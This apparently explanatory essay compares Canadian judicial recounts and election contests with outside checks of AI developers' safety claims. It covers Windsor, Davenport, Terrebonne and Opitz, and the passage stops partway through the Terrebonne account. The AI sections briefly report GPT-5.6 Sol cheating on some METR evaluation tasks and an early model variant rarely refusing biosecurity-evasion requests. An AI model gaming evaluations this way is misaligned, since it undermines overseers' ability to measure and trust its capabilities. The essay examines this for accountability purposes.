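# Recounts, contested elections and the checking of AI developers' safety claims

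## Two ways to question a result

Companies that develop advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities and publish the results, and outside bodies have begun to check what the companies publish. In the simplest check, an outsider adds up the developer's figures and compares the total with the published one. A matching total shows at least that the developer added correctly, but the figures may still come from a poor test.

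Election law has dealt with a similar difficulty for much longer. Officials can miscount the votes in a sound election, or correctly count the votes in an election that went wrong before counting began. Canadian federal law has a separate proceeding for each kind of complaint.

### The recount and the contest

A recount settles how many votes each candidate received. Under Part 14 of the Government of Canada's *Canada Elections Act* (2000), a judge who sits in the electoral district runs it. The returning officer, the official in charge of the election in that district, must ask for a recount if the gap between the leader and another candidate is less than one thousandth of the votes cast. An elector may also apply, but needs a credible witness to swear that someone miscounted or wrongly rejected ballots, wrote down a wrong number, or added up the results incorrectly. The judge either adds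 the reported votes again or counts the ballots again, then issues a certificate with the number of votes for each candidate. The new numbers can change who wins. A handbook from Elections Canada, the agency that runs federal elections, calls a recount "a formal means of verifying the count of the votes cast" (quoted by eCampusOntario).

A contest is a court application to have the election itself declared void or annulled. Under Part 20 of the Act, as published by the Government of Canada, a candidate in the district or an elector who was eligible to vote there may apply to the Federal Court or to a court the Act names for the province or territory. The applicant must show either that the elected candidate was not eligible to stand, or that "irregularities, fraud or corrupt or illegal practices" affected the result. (An irregularity is roughly a serious fault in how officials ran the election,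 though the courts use a more exact test.) The court must declare the election null and void if the winner was ineligible, but may choose whether to annul it on the other grounds. Part 20 does not let the court correct the total and name a different winner. Either side may appeal to the Supreme Court of Canada.

The Act expressly bars anyone from contesting an election on grounds that would support an application for a recount, so a complaint about the adding can go only to the recount judge. A correct recount does not protect an election from a contest. A judge correctly recounted the 2025 vote in the Quebec district of Terrebonne, but the Supreme Court of Canada still annulled the election, for reasons it gave in *Sinclair-Desgagné v. Canada (Chief Electoral Officer)* (2026).

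### From a test to a published claim

A safety claim is a developer's statement, which can be as short as a sentence, that a model is below a stated danger level or that its safeguards work. In July 2026 OpenAI released three models with a system card, the report a developer publishes alongside a new model. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states, "None of them reach our High threshold in AI Self-Improvement". Self-improvement here means using AI to speed up the building of better AI. Anthropic similarly wrote that its model Claude Opus 5 "does not cross the automated AI R&D capability threshold" set in Anthropic's safety policy.

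OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, the policy behind its thresholds, commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches a High threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. For a model that reaches the Critical threshold, the next level up, the framework also requires safeguards during development. Two models released on the same day can fall on different sides of a threshold. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the passage from November 2026 in which OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol does not.

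To get to a sentence like that, a developer starts with an evaluation, a test of an AI model that yields a score. Staff assemble a set of tasks, such as programming problems or questions about laboratory work, and decide which tools the model may use, how long it may work, and how many attempts it gets. Elicitation is their effort to bring out the most the model can do. In METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template policy from a nonprofit that tests AI models, this includes trying out several scaffolds (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps), training the model to use tools, and reading through its attempts to check for simple failures.

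A computer stores a transcript of each task, which records what the model was given and what it did. A person or a program then grades each transcript, often as pass or fail, and the grades together make up the score. The developer compares the score with a threshold, the score at which it has said it will treat a model as dangerous or add safeguards, and someone then writes the safety claim based on that comparison. In METR's template the comparison is mechanical. The template lists benchmark scores, and a model counts as below the threshold only if it does worse than all of them.

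The large developers use judgment as well as arithmetic in the last step of a safety assessment. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations that OpenAI used to assess High self-improvement from "additional informational assessments", and under the company's framework a group of its own leaders makes recommendations about safeguards. Anthropic supported its claim about Opus 5 partly by saying that the model is not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers, which is more a judgment about work inside the company than a tally of grades. In a later system card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior (a model acting on aims its makers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in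 cybersecurity evaluations. An outsider cannot check that reasoning by redoing a sum. A safety claim usually rests on scores, but it may also rest on other grounds, which a check of the scores does not test.

### Recomputation, rerun and process review

In a hypothetical case, a developer promises to add safeguards if its model passes 50 of 100 tasks, then reports that the model passed 46. An assessor, a person or body outside the developer that checks its safety claims, could check that result in quite different ways.

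Recomputation means deriving the reported score again from the stored records, without retesting the model. The assessor might either accept the developer's grades and count the passes, as a recount judge may add up the reported votes, or regrade the 100 transcripts, as the judge may go back to the ballots. If the score is again 46, the assessor has confirmed that these transcripts give this score under this grading rule.

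A recomputed score is only as settled as the rule used to grade it, and a different rule can change the score greatly. In June, METR (2026) reported on the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's three July models. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. The model had cheated in some attempts. METR's standard rule counts those attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, as R&D World reported. Counting them as successes raised it past 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400. An assessor with the transcripts and any one of these rules could recompute the matching figure and find no mistake in it. METR itself did not regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold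 for self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The spread is extreme, partly because discarding the cheating left no data for several of the long tasks, and most scores will not vary this much.

A rerun tests the model again. It produces new transcripts and may well produce a different score, even if nobody made an error the first time. OpenAI gave an example in July 2026 using ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of games whose workings a model has to learn as it plays. The standard test software discards the oldest messages once a conversation passes 175,000 characters, so the model loses some of what it has seen and done. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the company let the model retain its earlier reasoning and replaced the discarding with compaction,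 which better preserves what the model has learned. The lower and higher scores could both be calculated correctly. The nearest thing to a rerun in Canadian elections is the by-election that fills a seat after an annulment. People vote again and may choose someone else, even if nobody miscounted the first time.

Process review means examining how the records behind a score were produced, including which model the developer tested, on which tasks, in how many attempts and under what conditions. In the invented case, the assessor would want to know whether the model that passed 46 tasks is the one now on sale, and whether there were originally 120 tasks and 20 were dropped, neither of which a recount of the passes would show.

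It matters which model was tested, because one product name can cover several versions. SecureBio, an organization that works on biological risks, tested OpenAI's newest flagship before its release, partly to see whether its safeguards against biological misuse worked. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI supplied variants that shared one underlying model but had different safeguards. One early variant, with the separate screening programs switched off, rarely refused the requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI sent an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards refused throughout. By the end of these tests, which took less than three weeks, someone could have published either "rarely refuses" or "always refuses" as an accurate result for GPT-6.2 Astra. To judge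 either result, a reader has to know which variant it describes, which is a fact about the process.

### Is a narrow check worth having?

One position is that a check of the numbers alone is valuable because it is narrow. It is quick and cheap, and it leaves little to dispute, since anyone with the same records and the same rule should reach the same answer. It also protects secrets, because the assessor need not see how the developer built the model. Canada's recount is also relatively quick and cheap. The judge must set a date within four days, and an elector who applies deposits $250, whereas a contest requires security of at least $1,000 and can go to the Supreme Court. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) agree that many details that bear on safety are legitimately confidential and that the cost of an audit rises with the confidence it aims to give, but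 they still want auditors to have deep access to non-public information, under arrangements that keep it secure.

The opposing position is that checking only the numbers certifies whatever process produced them. A developer that gave its model an easy test, or made little effort to bring out what the model could do, would pass a recomputation every time if it did the arithmetic honestly. It could then advertise that an independent body had confirmed its results. Brundage and colleagues share this worry and argue that auditors should be able to set their own measures "rather than simply validating companies' preselected approaches". They also note that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld its negative findings. Reviewing the process is the obvious remedy, but it requires access that assessors cannot always count on. METR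 (2026), for instance, checked Claude Mythos 5.2 with remote access to the model and some information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit METR's text.

Both sides agree that a wrong total is worth catching. They disagree partly about how often misleading safety claims come from bad arithmetic and how often from bad tests, and partly about how people read a certificate. The recount judge's certificate contains only vote totals and doesn't cover the fairness of the election. It can be this limited because anyone with a complaint about fairness can take it elsewhere. A certificate that an AI developer's score is correct would be just as limited, and without a process review alongside it, readers might easily assume it covered more than the score.

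The comparison with elections is a tool for thinking, and its limits need testing as much as the two positions do. It is already imperfect in two ways. An agency with no candidate in the race runs Canada's elections, whereas an AI developer may choose, run and grade its own test and set the threshold. The judge in a recount also works toward a number that decides the outcome, while the sentence in a system card may depend on a judgment that nobody quantified.

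## What a judicial recount examines

Before a close federal result in Canada reaches a judge, an official has already checked it. Election officers at each polling station write their totals on a form, the statement of the vote, and the returning officer uses those forms to validate the district's result. If a form is missing or looks wrong, the returning officer may open the ballot box to look for a copy, but may not open an envelope that appears to contain ballots. Validation therefore catches errors in writing down or adding up the totals, but not mistakes in how officers read or counted the ballots. It can still change the margin considerably. In the Ontario district of Windsor-Tecumseh-Lakeshore, in the April 2025 general election, it cut the Conservative Kathy Borrelli's lead over the Liberal incumbent, Irek Kusmierczyk, from 233 votes to 77.

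### How a recount starts and ends

Section 300 of the Canada Elections Act requires an automatic recount when the margin is below one thousandth of the votes cast. The returning officer must request it within four days after validation. Voters in Windsor cast 70,546 ballots, according to AM800 CKLW's *The ballots will tell the tale* (2025), so an automatic recount required a margin of 70 or less, and Borrelli led by 77.

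Kusmierczyk therefore had to apply under section 301, which lets any elector request a recount within four days after the returning officer certifies the result. The section sets no maximum margin, but the applicant needs sworn evidence of a mistake in the count, which can include wrongly rejecting a ballot. Kusmierczyk's lawyers presented 14 affidavits from scrutineers, the people who watch the count for the candidates. According to AM800 CKLW's *Judicial recount ordered in riding of Windsor-Tecumseh-Lakeshore* (2025), the affidavits gave examples of rejected ballots that the lawyers argued showed the voter's intent clearly. Borrelli did not oppose the request, and the judge granted it.

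The main dispute in *Bravo v. Chief Electoral Officer*, a 2021 case from the Toronto district of Davenport, was how much evidence an applicant needs. Alejandra Bravo of the New Democratic Party had lost to the Liberal Julie Dzerowicz by 76 votes. Her evidence was largely about unused ballots. According to a law firm's summary of the judgment, Gardiner Roberts' *Incorrect Counting Of Unused Ballots Results In Judicial Recount* (2021), officers at a number of polling stations had not counted their unused ballots. On some statements, the votes, spoiled ballots and unused ballots did not add up to the number of ballots supplied, and others recorded more voters than votes. Ballots come in books of 50, and the returning officer testified that reported supplies that were not multiples of 50 did "not make any sense".

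Dzerowicz's lawyer argued that only mistakes about ballots actually cast should count, and that the court should ask for stronger evidence. The judge disagreed on both points. If officers miscounted the unused ballots, nobody can tell without a recount whether they miscounted anything else. The judge also found that section 301 has no materiality test, which would require an applicant to show that the mistakes could have changed the winner, and that Parliament could add one if it wanted to.

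That reading fits the words of the section, but it makes a recount easy to obtain, since few districts get through an election day without a clerical mistake. The main restraint is section 309, under which an applicant whose recount leaves the winner in place must pay the winner's legal costs. Section 307 lets the judge stop a recount at the applicant's request, unless the recount was automatic. Bravo made that request on October 15, three days after the counting began. By then, The Canadian Press (2021) reported, it was clear that the result would be the same. Elections Canada's *Judicial recount terminated in the electoral district of Davenport* (2021) confirmed that the validated totals, 19,930 to 19,854, still stood, so any small errors in them were left uncorrected.

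A recount proceeds as continuously as practicable, normally breaking from 6 p.m. to 9 a.m., and the judge supervises the sealing of the ballots at each break. When the recount is complete, the judge seals each polling station's ballots separately and prepares the certificate, under section 308. The original goes to the returning officer and a copy to every candidate.

The Act changed in March and June 2026, but these rules stayed the same. In the text that the Government of Canada published after the March change, no section of Part 14 has an amendment later than 2018. The June changes came from the Government of Canada's *Strong and Free Elections Act* (2026), which deals mostly with foreign influence, bribery, political money and penalties. It amends neither Part 14 nor Schedule 4, which sets out the procedure for recounting ballots.

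### Three depths of recount

Section 304(1) lets the judge recount in three ways, each of which reaches further into the records than the one before.

The judge may simply add up the votes reported in the statements of the vote. This catches a returning officer's addition errors, but not the error of an election officer who counted 112 ballots and wrote down 121, because the judge adds up the same wrong number.

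The judge may instead count the valid ballots, those that officers accepted as votes for a candidate. This would expose the 121 and any ballot that an officer put in the wrong candidate's pile, but it would not include ballots that officers wrongly rejected.

In the most thorough kind of recount, the judge counts all the ballots that officials returned, and may open the sealed envelopes of counted, rejected, spoiled and unused ballots. Only this kind of recount could address Kusmierczyk's complaint, which was about rejected ballots. The candidates can agree at any point to go back to adding up the statements.

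The Windsor recount included the rejected ballots, and its results suggest that more than one kind of mistake had occurred. Sarnia News Today's *Ballot count complete in Windsor-Tecumseh-Lakeshore recount* reported that Borrelli had 32,062 votes at validation and Kusmierczyk had 31,985. Sarnia News Today's *Borrelli's win confirmed after recount* (2025) reported that after three days of counting by hand she had 32,090 and he had 32,086, so she won by four votes. The number of rejected ballots fell from 536 to 458 during the recount.

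| | After validation | After the recount | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrelli | 32,062 | 32,090 | +28 |
| Kusmierczyk | 31,985 | 32,086 | +101 |
| Rejected ballots | 536 | 458 | −78 |

The two candidates together gained 129 votes, but the recount accepted only 78 more ballots, which leaves at least 51 votes to explain. Either officers had also miscounted, or the recount took votes away from the other five candidates. Adding up the statements again could only have caught a mistake in the returning officer's sum, and would probably have left the margin at 77.

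### What the judge may not look at

Even the most thorough recount uses a narrow set of evidence. Under section 304(2), a judge recounting all the ballots may open the envelopes that hold them, but not any that appear to contain other documents or refer to any other election documents, so the records of who voted stay closed. If 50 people with no right to vote in the district had cast ballots, the judge would count those ballots because they would look like all the others.

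The Act allows two exceptions, both of which rely on witnesses. If a ballot box or a statement of the vote is missing, the judge can summon people to establish what happened and order them to bring the necessary documents. The judge can also summon any election officer to give evidence under oath. Elections Canada's 2006 handbook *Judicial Recounts*, written for an earlier version of Part 14, explains that a judge without the poll book (the polling station's own record) may be unable to see why an officer accepted or rejected a particular ballot, and can ask the officer to explain.

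That power is for clearing up the count and does not turn the recount into a general inquiry. The handbook cites *Gerrard v. Hilstrom*, a 1997 Manitoba case in which the judge noted that a recount depends on an error by the officials who counted, and that complaints about the integrity of the process belong in another proceeding. Grounds for a recount, likewise, cannot be raised in an election contest.

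As the Davenport application shows, a statement that records more voters than votes can help an applicant get a recount, but the limit prevents the judge running the recount from opening the voting records to find out why the numbers differ. Counting the ballots again may show that an officer missed some. If the ballots match the reported votes, questioning the officer is about the only way left to explain the discrepancy.

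### One ballot through Schedule 4

Some of the rejected ballots that the Windsor scrutineers described had a check mark in the circle beside Kusmierczyk's name and a message such as "Go Irek!". Suppose one of these is in ballot box 57.

The box goes to a recount team. The returning officer appoints a handler, who alone touches the ballots during the examination, and a recorder, who keeps the report on the box. Each candidate may add a representative. A team may not receive a box from a polling station where its handler or recorder worked, since that person would be checking their own count. The rule does not cover the candidates' representatives, who are there to take sides and sit across the table from their opponents.

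The team begins with the envelope of rejected ballots. The handler puts each ballot on a pile and invites everyone to examine it without touching it. If they all agree that the officer was right to reject it, it stays where it is. If they all agree that it is a vote for Kusmierczyk, the handler moves it to the envelope for his votes and the recorder notes the reason. In either case, the judge reviews the team's report on the box and need not see the ballot.

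Suppose the Conservative representative objects to counting it. Each candidate's representative may call over a colleague or a lawyer to argue the point at the table. If the team still does not agree unanimously, the ballot becomes a disputed ballot. The handler writes a number on the back (57-1 for the first from that box) and puts the ballot in a separate envelope. The recorder enters it in a register and notes where it came from.

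Once the team has finished the box, staff photocopy both sides of the disputed ballot for the judge and the parties, and the judge sets a time to hear the parties. Whoever opposes the original classification normally goes first, as the applicant. Here that would be the Liberals, because the officer had rejected the ballot. The judge records the ruling in the report on box 57, and the ballot goes into the matching envelope. Someone the judge has chosen copies the final results for each box into a master report. The parties can compare the reports and point out discrepancies before the judge draws up the certificate.

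Because the decision must be unanimous, either side can send any ballot to the judge by refusing to agree. There is no public count of how often this happened in Windsor. When the legal arguments began, an Elections Canada representative could not say how many ballots the parties would dispute, according to AM800 CKLW's *Windsor-Tecumseh-Lakeshore recount done, legal arguments underway* (2025). The hearing was closed, the media could not report the arguments, and news reports of the outcome give no number. The final margin was four votes, so a few rulings could have decided the seat.

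### Deciding what counts as a vote

A recount the same month in Terra Nova-The Peninsulas, in rural Newfoundland, left a fuller record. Justice Garrett Handrigan ruled on 1,041 disputed ballots, a number he called "unprecedented". In his report, as described by The Canadian Press (2025) in *How a judge handled an unprecedented 1041 disputed ballots in a tight NL recount*, he estimated that perhaps half were marked in the rectangle containing the candidate's name instead of the circle beside it. Lawyers for the Liberal, Anthony Germain, argued that rejecting these ballots would disenfranchise the voters. Lawyers for the Conservative, Jonathan Rowe, answered that the Act requires officials to reject any ballot without a mark in the circle. Handrigan followed the Act and rejected them. In all, he rejected more than 675 of the disputed ballots.

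Germain had led by 12 votes after validation, and Rowe won the recount by 12. The press report does not break down the rectangle ballots by candidate, so it does not show who would have won if Handrigan had accepted them. But a slight imbalance in Germain's favor could have changed the result. If there were 500 such ballots and they favored him by 257 to 243, accepting them would have given him the seat by two votes.

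A recount therefore involves judgment as well as arithmetic. Two judges could count the same ballots accurately and name different winners because they disagreed about which marks make a vote. (An assessor who regrades an AI model's transcripts must similarly decide what counts as a pass.) But the judge is bound by the requirement about the circle, which Parliament wrote before anyone knew whom it would help, and decides how it applies to each disputed ballot after hearing both sides. The judge considers only what is on the paper, not whether the person who marked it had a right to vote.

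### Whether the ballots are the right ones

A recount cannot test whether the ballot boxes hold every ballot that eligible voters cast and no others. Minutes before the recount in Windsor started, Justice Ross MacFarlane said, "The ballots will tell the tale," but the ballots can show the true result only if that condition holds. If someone had swapped 20 real ballots for forged ones before the first count, the recount teams would have confirmed the false total. If the swap came after the first count, the teams would have found a difference from the statement of the vote, could easily have taken it for an officer's mistake, and would then have replaced a true number with a false one.

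Ballots can also go missing from a result without any fraud. Elections Canada disclosed in its report on the 2025 election that the official results in three districts left out a total of 1,289 special ballots (those cast by mail or at an election office) that officials had counted. In Terrebonne, the recount could not include a mailed ballot that came back to the voter because of a wrong postal code, an error The Canadian Press reported.

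Election-audit researchers have worked on this problem for years, mainly because of American voting machines. In 2012 Philip Stark and David Wagner proposed "evidence-based elections". Appel and Stark's *Evidence-Based Elections* (2020) states the principle that officials should find the true winner and give the public convincing evidence that they did. *A Trustworthy Electronic Voting System for Australian Federal Elections* (2018) summarizes the 2012 proposal in three parts. The voting system must leave a record that people can use to detect and correct software errors. A compliance audit then checks whether officials protected that record, and a risk-limiting audit uses the record to check the reported winner.

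A risk-limiting audit is a check of the outcome with a statistical guarantee. If the reported winner is wrong, the audit has at least a fixed chance of correcting the result. With a risk limit of 5 percent, that chance is at least 95 percent. Auditors examine randomly chosen ballots until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough, and if it never is, they count everything by hand. Appel and Stark give a rule of thumb for one efficient method, which compares individual ballots with the machine's record of each. At a 5 percent risk limit, and if no errors turn up, the number of ballots to examine is roughly

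7 ÷ (margin in votes ÷ total ballots).

The margin in California's 2018 primary for governor was 618,215 votes out of 7,060,646 ballots, or nearly 9 percent, so a sample of about 80 ballots from the whole state would have been enough to check the result. For Windsor's final margin of four votes in 70,546, the formula gives a sample of more than 120,000 ballots, which is more than there were, so sampling saves no work in a race that close.

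If auditors count every ballot by hand, the risk limit falls to zero, and in that sense a complete Canadian recount is as strong as a check of the outcome can be. But in this literature the "correct" outcome means whatever a full and accurate hand count of the paper would show. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) points out that a risk-limiting audit generally cannot detect that the paper is unreliable. Counting more ballots doesn't help, because they come from the same boxes.

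The compliance audit examines the ballot boxes and the people who handled them. In Appel and Stark's version, auditors first account for the ballots. The number that officials sent to each polling place should equal the number that came back cast, spoiled or unused, and ballots should not outnumber signatures in the poll book. Bravo used much the same arithmetic in Davenport. The auditors also check that the count included eligible voters' ballots and no others. To check custody, they compare the seal numbers with the records, read the logs and watch surveillance video of the storage rooms. They also review voters' complaints and problems that poll workers noted.

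The compliance audit has to come before the outcome audit because the outcome audit assumes the paper is correct. If the paper is wrong, a flawless count may confirm the wrong winner, or even replace the right winner with the wrong one, as in the swapped-ballots example. Benaloh, Jones and colleagues (2011), in *SOBA*, concluded that if an election fails its compliance audit, officials should declare no outcome and hold the election again. They also put the burden of proof on officials, so an election fails unless auditors find strong evidence that staff followed the procedures, even if nobody has found evidence that staff broke them.

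That standard is considerably stricter than the law. Benaloh and colleagues observed that in many American states a full hand count would be legally correct even if everyone knew that someone had tampered with the paper, which they considered a defect in the recount laws. In Canada, a returning officer must keep others away from the ballot boxes and record the condition of the seals. Since June 2026, candidates may also sign the seals on advance-poll boxes each day, and an officer who hands over such a box must record the transfer and make sure the candidates get written notice. But Part 14 does not require the judge, before certifying the count, to assess whether officials followed these rules.

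Canada holds the recount first, within days, and a court looks at how the election was run only later, if someone brings a contest. Speed is a reasonable argument for this order, since the Windsor recount had to finish in time for Parliament's return on May 26, and a full review of ballot custody across a district could take much longer. But some American jurisdictions already do parts of a compliance audit while they finalize their results, so auditing first might add only a modest delay. Canadian voters also mark their ballots by hand, so there is no concern that a machine printed something the voter did not choose, but what happened to the ballot afterwards is still a concern. Appel and Stark would make a compliance audit a standard part of every recount, because without one the public has little reason to trust that the recount will find the true winner.

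## What a contested election decides

A recount judge who suspects that ineligible people voted can do almost nothing about it. That complaint belongs in a contest, which section 522 of the Canada Elections Act makes the only way to challenge an election's validity. The court in a contest can examine registration certificates and poll books, which stay closed during a recount. Unless the winner was ineligible, the applicant must prove both that officials made mistakes and that those mistakes affected the result. Most of the case law is about what is needed to prove that effect.

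### Who may apply and what the court may order

Under section 526 in Part 20 of the Canada Elections Act, a candidate or elector who contests an election must serve the papers on the Attorney General, the Chief Electoral Officer (the head of Elections Canada), the returning officer and every candidate. Any of them can join the case by filing a notice within 15 days. An applicant needs the court's permission to withdraw, so two candidates cannot settle the case on their own.

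The court's powers depend on the ground for contesting the election. An ineligible winner loses the seat whatever the margin, because section 523 already makes the election null and void. For irregularities, fraud, or corrupt or illegal practices, the court "may annul" the election under section 531(2), though the Supreme Court has since narrowed that discretion considerably.

An applicant who alleges irregularities or fraud must apply within 30 days after the *Canada Gazette* publishes the result or after the applicant knew or should have known of the problem, whichever is later. Part 20 sets no deadline for a complaint that the winner was ineligible.

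Parliament wanted contests to be quick. The court must deal with them "without delay and in a summary way". In practice it relies largely on documents and hears oral evidence only in specific circumstances. The appellant has eight days to file an appeal, which goes directly to the Supreme Court of Canada and can raise any question of law or fact. Meanwhile the declared winner keeps the seat, because an application does not affect any candidate's rights or obligations.

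Under section 524(2), a ground for a recount can't be used to contest an election, so any mistake the recount judge makes in reading ballots stands. In Terra Nova-The Peninsulas, the recount judge's rulings on disputed ballots could have decided the seat, but the losing candidate could not have asked a Part 20 court to look at those ballots again. The benefit of this rule is that the count becomes final within weeks, and a losing candidate can't spend a year disputing individual ballots.

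### Faulty paperwork in Etobicoke Centre

The leading case on irregularities came out of the general election of May 2011. In Etobicoke Centre, a Toronto district, the Conservative Ted Opitz beat the Liberal incumbent, Borys Wrzesnewskyj, by 26 votes. Wrzesnewskyj challenged the result over paperwork at the polling stations, without alleging fraud. Officials there had to check that each person was entitled to vote. Voters who were not on the list of electors could register by completing a certificate, and those without suitable identification could take an oath and have another elector vouch for them. At several polling stations, certificates were missing or lacked the voter's signature, or the record of who had vouched for whom was incomplete. A judge of the Ontario Superior Court struck out 79 votes and annulled the election because that number exceeded the winning margin.

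Opitz appealed, and in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Opitz v. Wrzesnewskyj* (2012) four judges restored his victory over the dissent of three.

Lower courts had taken two approaches to such cases. Under the strict procedural approach, a vote is invalid if an official departed from any of the procedures for establishing that the voter was entitled to vote. Under the substantive approach, a vote is invalid only if the voter was not in fact entitled to vote. The majority chose the substantive approach. It reasoned that the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects the right to vote and that the procedures exist to help people exercise that right, so a citizen should not lose a vote because a clerk filled in a form badly.

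From this the majority derived a two-step test. The applicant must first show an irregularity, which the majority defined as a breach of a provision of the Act designed to establish a voter's entitlement. The applicant must then show that the irregularity affected the result, meaning that someone who was not entitled to vote did vote. Circumstantial evidence is acceptable. The winner can respond with evidence, including evidence that emerged after the election, that no breach occurred or that the voter was entitled despite the breach. Any Canadian citizen who is at least 18 and lives in the district is entitled to vote.

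The majority then went through the disputed polling stations and restored at least 59 of the 79 votes.

| Polling stations | Votes | Fault in the records | What the majority found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 and 426 | 41 | Registration certificates missing | No irregularity proved; evidence suggested that officials had mislaid completed certificates |
| 174 | 8 | Voters who needed vouching identified by their relationship to the person vouching, and not by full name | No irregularity proved; the list of electors suggested proper vouching |
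| 89 | 10 | Certificates signed by the official and not by the voter | An irregularity, but the voters were probably entitled to vote |

The remaining 20 votes could not overturn a margin of 26, so the majority said only that it had no reason to think any of those voters lacked the right to vote.

The 41 missing certificates are the hardest part of the case. If nobody ever completed them, 41 people voted without registering properly, which would have satisfied the first step. If officials completed them and lost them later, nothing had gone wrong at the polling station. The majority resolved the doubt against Wrzesnewskyj, who had to prove that an irregularity was more likely than not. It also held that the trial judge had misstated this burden five times, so the winner may in effect have had to prove that the votes were good. Thirteen of the 41 voters were named on a list of electors somewhere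 in the district, which was direct proof that they were entitled to vote.

Benaloh and colleagues put the burden of proof on officials, so they would count 41 missing certificates against the election. Under *Opitz*, missing records mostly hurt the person complaining about them.

### The dissent on entitlement

Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin and two colleagues would have annulled the election. They disagreed with the majority about what entitles a person to vote. They read the Act as requiring a person to be registered and properly identified, as well as qualified by age and citizenship. In their view, an official should not give a ballot to anyone who has not yet met these conditions, and nothing in the Act suggests that such a person may vote anyway and establish the entitlement later.

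They also defined an irregularity differently, as any failure to comply with the Act's requirements that was not merely technical or trivial. In their view, an irregularity affected the result if it was of a type that could do so and involved enough votes.

This view has considerable merit. Officials cannot investigate a stranger's citizenship at a polling station, so the documents are the only safeguard at the moment of voting. If a court excuses missing documents whenever the voter later turns out to be genuine, an applicant has to identify impostors, who are the people least likely to have left a reliable record. The majority's test may therefore work least well against the people it is meant to exclude.

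The objection to the dissent is that its remedy would punish voters for an official's mistake. Voters at polling station 89 registered and voted, but the official signed in the place meant for them. Throwing out such votes would give every losing candidate in a close race a reason to search the files for unsigned forms. The majority also accused the dissent of inconsistency, because the dissenting judges were willing to restore the votes of the 13 people whose names appeared on lists, although on their own theory a voter must establish entitlement before receiving the ballot.

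### The magic number test

Once a court knows how many votes are invalid, it has to decide whether there are enough to matter. The majority in *Opitz* used what it called the magic number test, under which a court should annul an election if the invalid votes equal or outnumber the winner's margin. In Etobicoke Centre the margin was 26 votes.

The majority adopted the test with some reluctance and left room for a more realistic one. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Supreme Court refuses to invalidate votes on basis of administrative error* explains that the test makes the unlikely assumption that every invalid vote went to the winner. If exactly 26 votes had been invalid, removing them could have produced a tie only if all 26 were for Opitz. If each of those voters had been equally likely to choose either of the two leading candidates, the chance of that would be 1 in 2²⁶, or about 1 in 67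 million. With all 79 of the votes that the trial judge struck out removed, Opitz would have lost the seat only if at least 53 of them were for him, and on the same assumption the chance of that is about 1 in 600.

The magic number test can therefore annul an election that almost certainly chose the right winner. It assumes that every invalid vote went to the winner, so the court does not have to estimate how those votes divided. An estimate, perhaps from the results at each polling station, would require the court to decide how large a risk of a wrong winner is too large, and Parliament has set no figure. Nobody could check the estimate either, because ballots are secret. Under *Opitz*, losing candidates must prove that each vote was invalid before they can count it, so the test is less generous to them than it looks.

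A court can find fraud and still let an election result stand if the challengers can't show that it affected enough votes to change the result. In *McEwing v. Canada (Attorney General)*, decided by the Federal Court in 2013, voters supported by the Council of Canadians, an advocacy group, challenged the 2011 results in six districts, citing evidence of telephone calls that had given voters false information about where to vote. The judge found that fraud had occurred, but not that it had affected the result in any district, and he let all six results stand. A court can count the ballots with missing certificates and compare that number with the margin, but this is harder to do for false calls, because a voter who stays home after hearing one leaves no ballot and perhaps no other record.

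### One envelope in Terrebonne

In Terrebonne, a district north of Montreal, the lead changed at each count after the general election of April 28, 2025. Global News reported that the Liberal Tatiana Auguste won on the first results, that validation put the Bloc Québécois incumbent, Nathalie Sinclair-Desgagné, ahead, and that the judicial recount, completed on May 10, gave the seat back to Auguste by one vote. The final totals were 23,352 and 23,351, according to the Wikipedia article *2026 Terrebonne federal by-election*. The recount was automatic, so Sinclair-Desgagné's lead after validation can't have been more than about 61 votes, one-thousandth of the roughly 61,000 ballots cast.

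The mistake that eventually undid this result happened while staff were preparing vote-by-mail kits. *The Supreme Court of Canada Annulled a Federal Election Riding Result* (Lee, 2026) gives the fullest account. An Elections Canada official was making labels for the prepaid return envelopes. He correctly entered the polling station's street address, city, province and the first three characters of its postal code, but for the last three characters he entered those of his home postal code. About four other people were working on the labels, and none of them noticed.

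The official noticed the mistake on April 6, Canadian Lawyer's *SCC explains why it annulled Terrebonne election over uncounted mail-in ballot* (2026) reported. He corrected the labels on kits that were still in the office and destroyed the defective ones. By his own estimate, at least 40 kits had already gone out, but he did not tell his supervisor or try to contact the voters. According to the judgment, as quoted by The Canadian Press (2026), he believed the mistake was doing no harm because completed ballots were arriving at the polling station as usual, some of them in envelopes with the wrong code.

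Emmanuelle Bossé was one of the voters with a defective envelope. According to Lee, she mailed her ballot 22 days before the election, which would be the day the official found his mistake. Canada Post sent it back marked "moved / unknown", and it reached her after the election. She said she had voted for Sinclair-Desgagné.

The recount could not include Bossé's ballot, so Sinclair-Desgagné contested the election in the Quebec Superior Court, arguing that an irregularity had affected the result.

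She lost there on October 27, 2025. The judge held that a wrong postal code, typed without dishonest or malicious intent, was human error and not an irregularity. He said he would not have annulled the election even if it had been one. According to the Canadian Bar Association's *Ensuring every vote counts* (CBA National Magazine, 2026), the judge also thought that Bossé could have used her tracking number to find out that the ballot had not arrived, and then voted another way.

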